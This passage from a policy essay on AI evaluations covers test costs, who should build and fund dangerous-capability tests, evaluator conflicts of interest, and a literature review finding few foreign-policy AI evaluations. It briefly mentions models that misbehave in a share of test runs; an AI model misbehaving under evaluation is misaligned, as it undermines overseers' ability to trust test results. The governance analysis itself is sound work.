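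The computing for C would probably be cheap. AISI estimates that one attempt at its older network range, with 100 million tokens, cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so ten attempts with each would cost less than $500. Skilled testers are the scarce resource. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests saving their time by running cheap public benchmarks first and calling in experts only if a model scores high. The score that triggers expert testing should be set low, as should a compute threshold that selects models for testing.

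### Who should build and pay for the tests

A developer has good reason to pay for Test A, which informs its own release decision, but none to pay for Test C, which could only lead a government to refuse an export licence. The people who would benefit from a test may not pay for it either. A $50,000 test that saved each of 1,000 hospitals $500 would be worth $500,000 in all, but no single hospital would buy it. This is a strong argument for funding such tests with public money.

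Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compare four ways to get a test built:

- A government institute builds it alone. The institute is independent and can use classified information, but the work is expensive.
- The institute builds it with hired experts, who add specialist knowledge but take effort to coordinate.
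- Outside groups build it with grants from an institute or an AI company. They can experiment and repeat each other's work, but officials have less control over quality.
- The AI company builds it. It has the expertise, but an interest in a flattering result.

The memo's first criterion for choosing who builds a test is ability, followed by sufficient speed and independence. If a capable developer isn't independent, a further criterion is whether officials could tell that the test didn't work. Tests for detailed help with advanced biological weapons may need classified information and deep access to the model, and the memo recommends government institutes for these. For tests of hacking misuse that need only ordinary access to the model, it recommends that public bodies fund several outside groups, and possibly also require AI companies to build tests that others can verify.

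The advice on hacking suits Test C, because anyone can download the free model. It suits Test A less well, because Test A's testers need an unreleased model with its safeguards off. UK AISI built its recent cyber ranges itself, in consultation with the NCSC.

The memo's contributors include employees of Apollo Research and SecureBio, outside groups of the kind that such grants would support. This is an example of a problem Leicht describes in the policy essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, though it doesn't make the advice wrong. Many leading evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can say that the campaigners are lobbying for their allies' jobs. Leicht wants to separate the people who run tests from the people who require companies to have them. Evaluators would be ordinary businesses with no cause to promote, hired by government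 institutes or civil society groups.

This would answer the charge of lobbying, but it could create another conflict if the evaluators' main customers were AI companies. Thurnherr and colleagues note that evaluators who depend on those companies for work have a reason to produce favourable results. Illinois's SB 315 runs that risk because it makes large developers retain their own outside auditors each year. A levy on developers would be better if a public body spent the money and chose both the questions and the evaluators. The memo also suggests that public bodies negotiate access to models on the evaluators' behalf. For a test like A, that would matter as much as the money.

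Leicht also worries about which tests get attention. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%, so evaluators have a reason to look for alarming results rather than precise ones. Every alarming result that changes nothing makes the next one easier to dismiss. Leicht proposes that evaluators or a neutral body attach a recommendation to each result, from "don't release this" to "release this without limits", and say whether it concerns the present model or the trend.

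Leicht's complaint about results that change nothing was fairer at the time of OpenAI's o1 model than after the pauses of 2026. The proposal is still useful, though a government tester that doesn't want to make recommendations could instead publish the decision-maker's own rule beside the result. OpenAI, for instance, had defined "Critical" in writing before its early tests of Astra, so it could report that it was unable to rule that level out.

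### Twelve papers on foreign policy

A public funder also has to choose subjects, and might start with those that few people have tested. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, looked for published work on evaluating or governing AI in diplomacy, sanctions, crises and war. Of 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, they judged 12 directly relevant.

That percentage is less informative than it looks, because most of the records are general AI papers and nearly any specialised subject would have a tiny share. Pozniak and Sania don't report the share for another field, such as medicine, for comparison. Only five of the 12 papers concern real foreign policy, and the other seven use strategy games, mostly *Diplomacy*. The researchers also excluded roughly 400 papers on related subjects, such as hacking, propaganda and general negotiation, though a foreign ministry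 might well find some of those papers useful.

The count probably also misses some relevant work. Pozniak and Sania searched only titles and abstracts, first by keyword and then with an AI model, and checked the important cases by hand. Their reference list includes a benchmark of AI models' foreign-policy preferences and another based on the United Nations, but neither is among the 12. They examined 500 of the more than 77,000 records that the keyword search had rejected and found no clear misses. That check alone can't rule out several hundred misses, but the search did find all 17 relevant papers they already knew of, so the number is probably much smaller. As they acknowledge, governments may also have classified tests that no search of public work would find.

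The shortage is probably real, but it doesn't show that new tests would be worth much. A first test can change people's estimates a lot because they know little beforehand, but a ministry that has already banned AI from crisis decisions would gain nothing from learning how badly a model handles them. Tests may also be scarce because they are hard to build. To score a model's warnings that a conflict is about to escalate, testers would need to know what each government really intended, which governments hide.

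Pozniak and Sania sensibly propose starting from the work that officials do and testing AI on one bounded task at a time, such as reviewing draft agreements. A ministry might have two lawyers read every draft, and be willing to replace the second with a model that missed fewer than 2% of troublesome clauses. It could test the model on 200 such clauses that its lawyers had found in old drafts. The model would have to find all 200, because a single miss would put the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 2.4%. The ministry would know before the test what it would do with either result.
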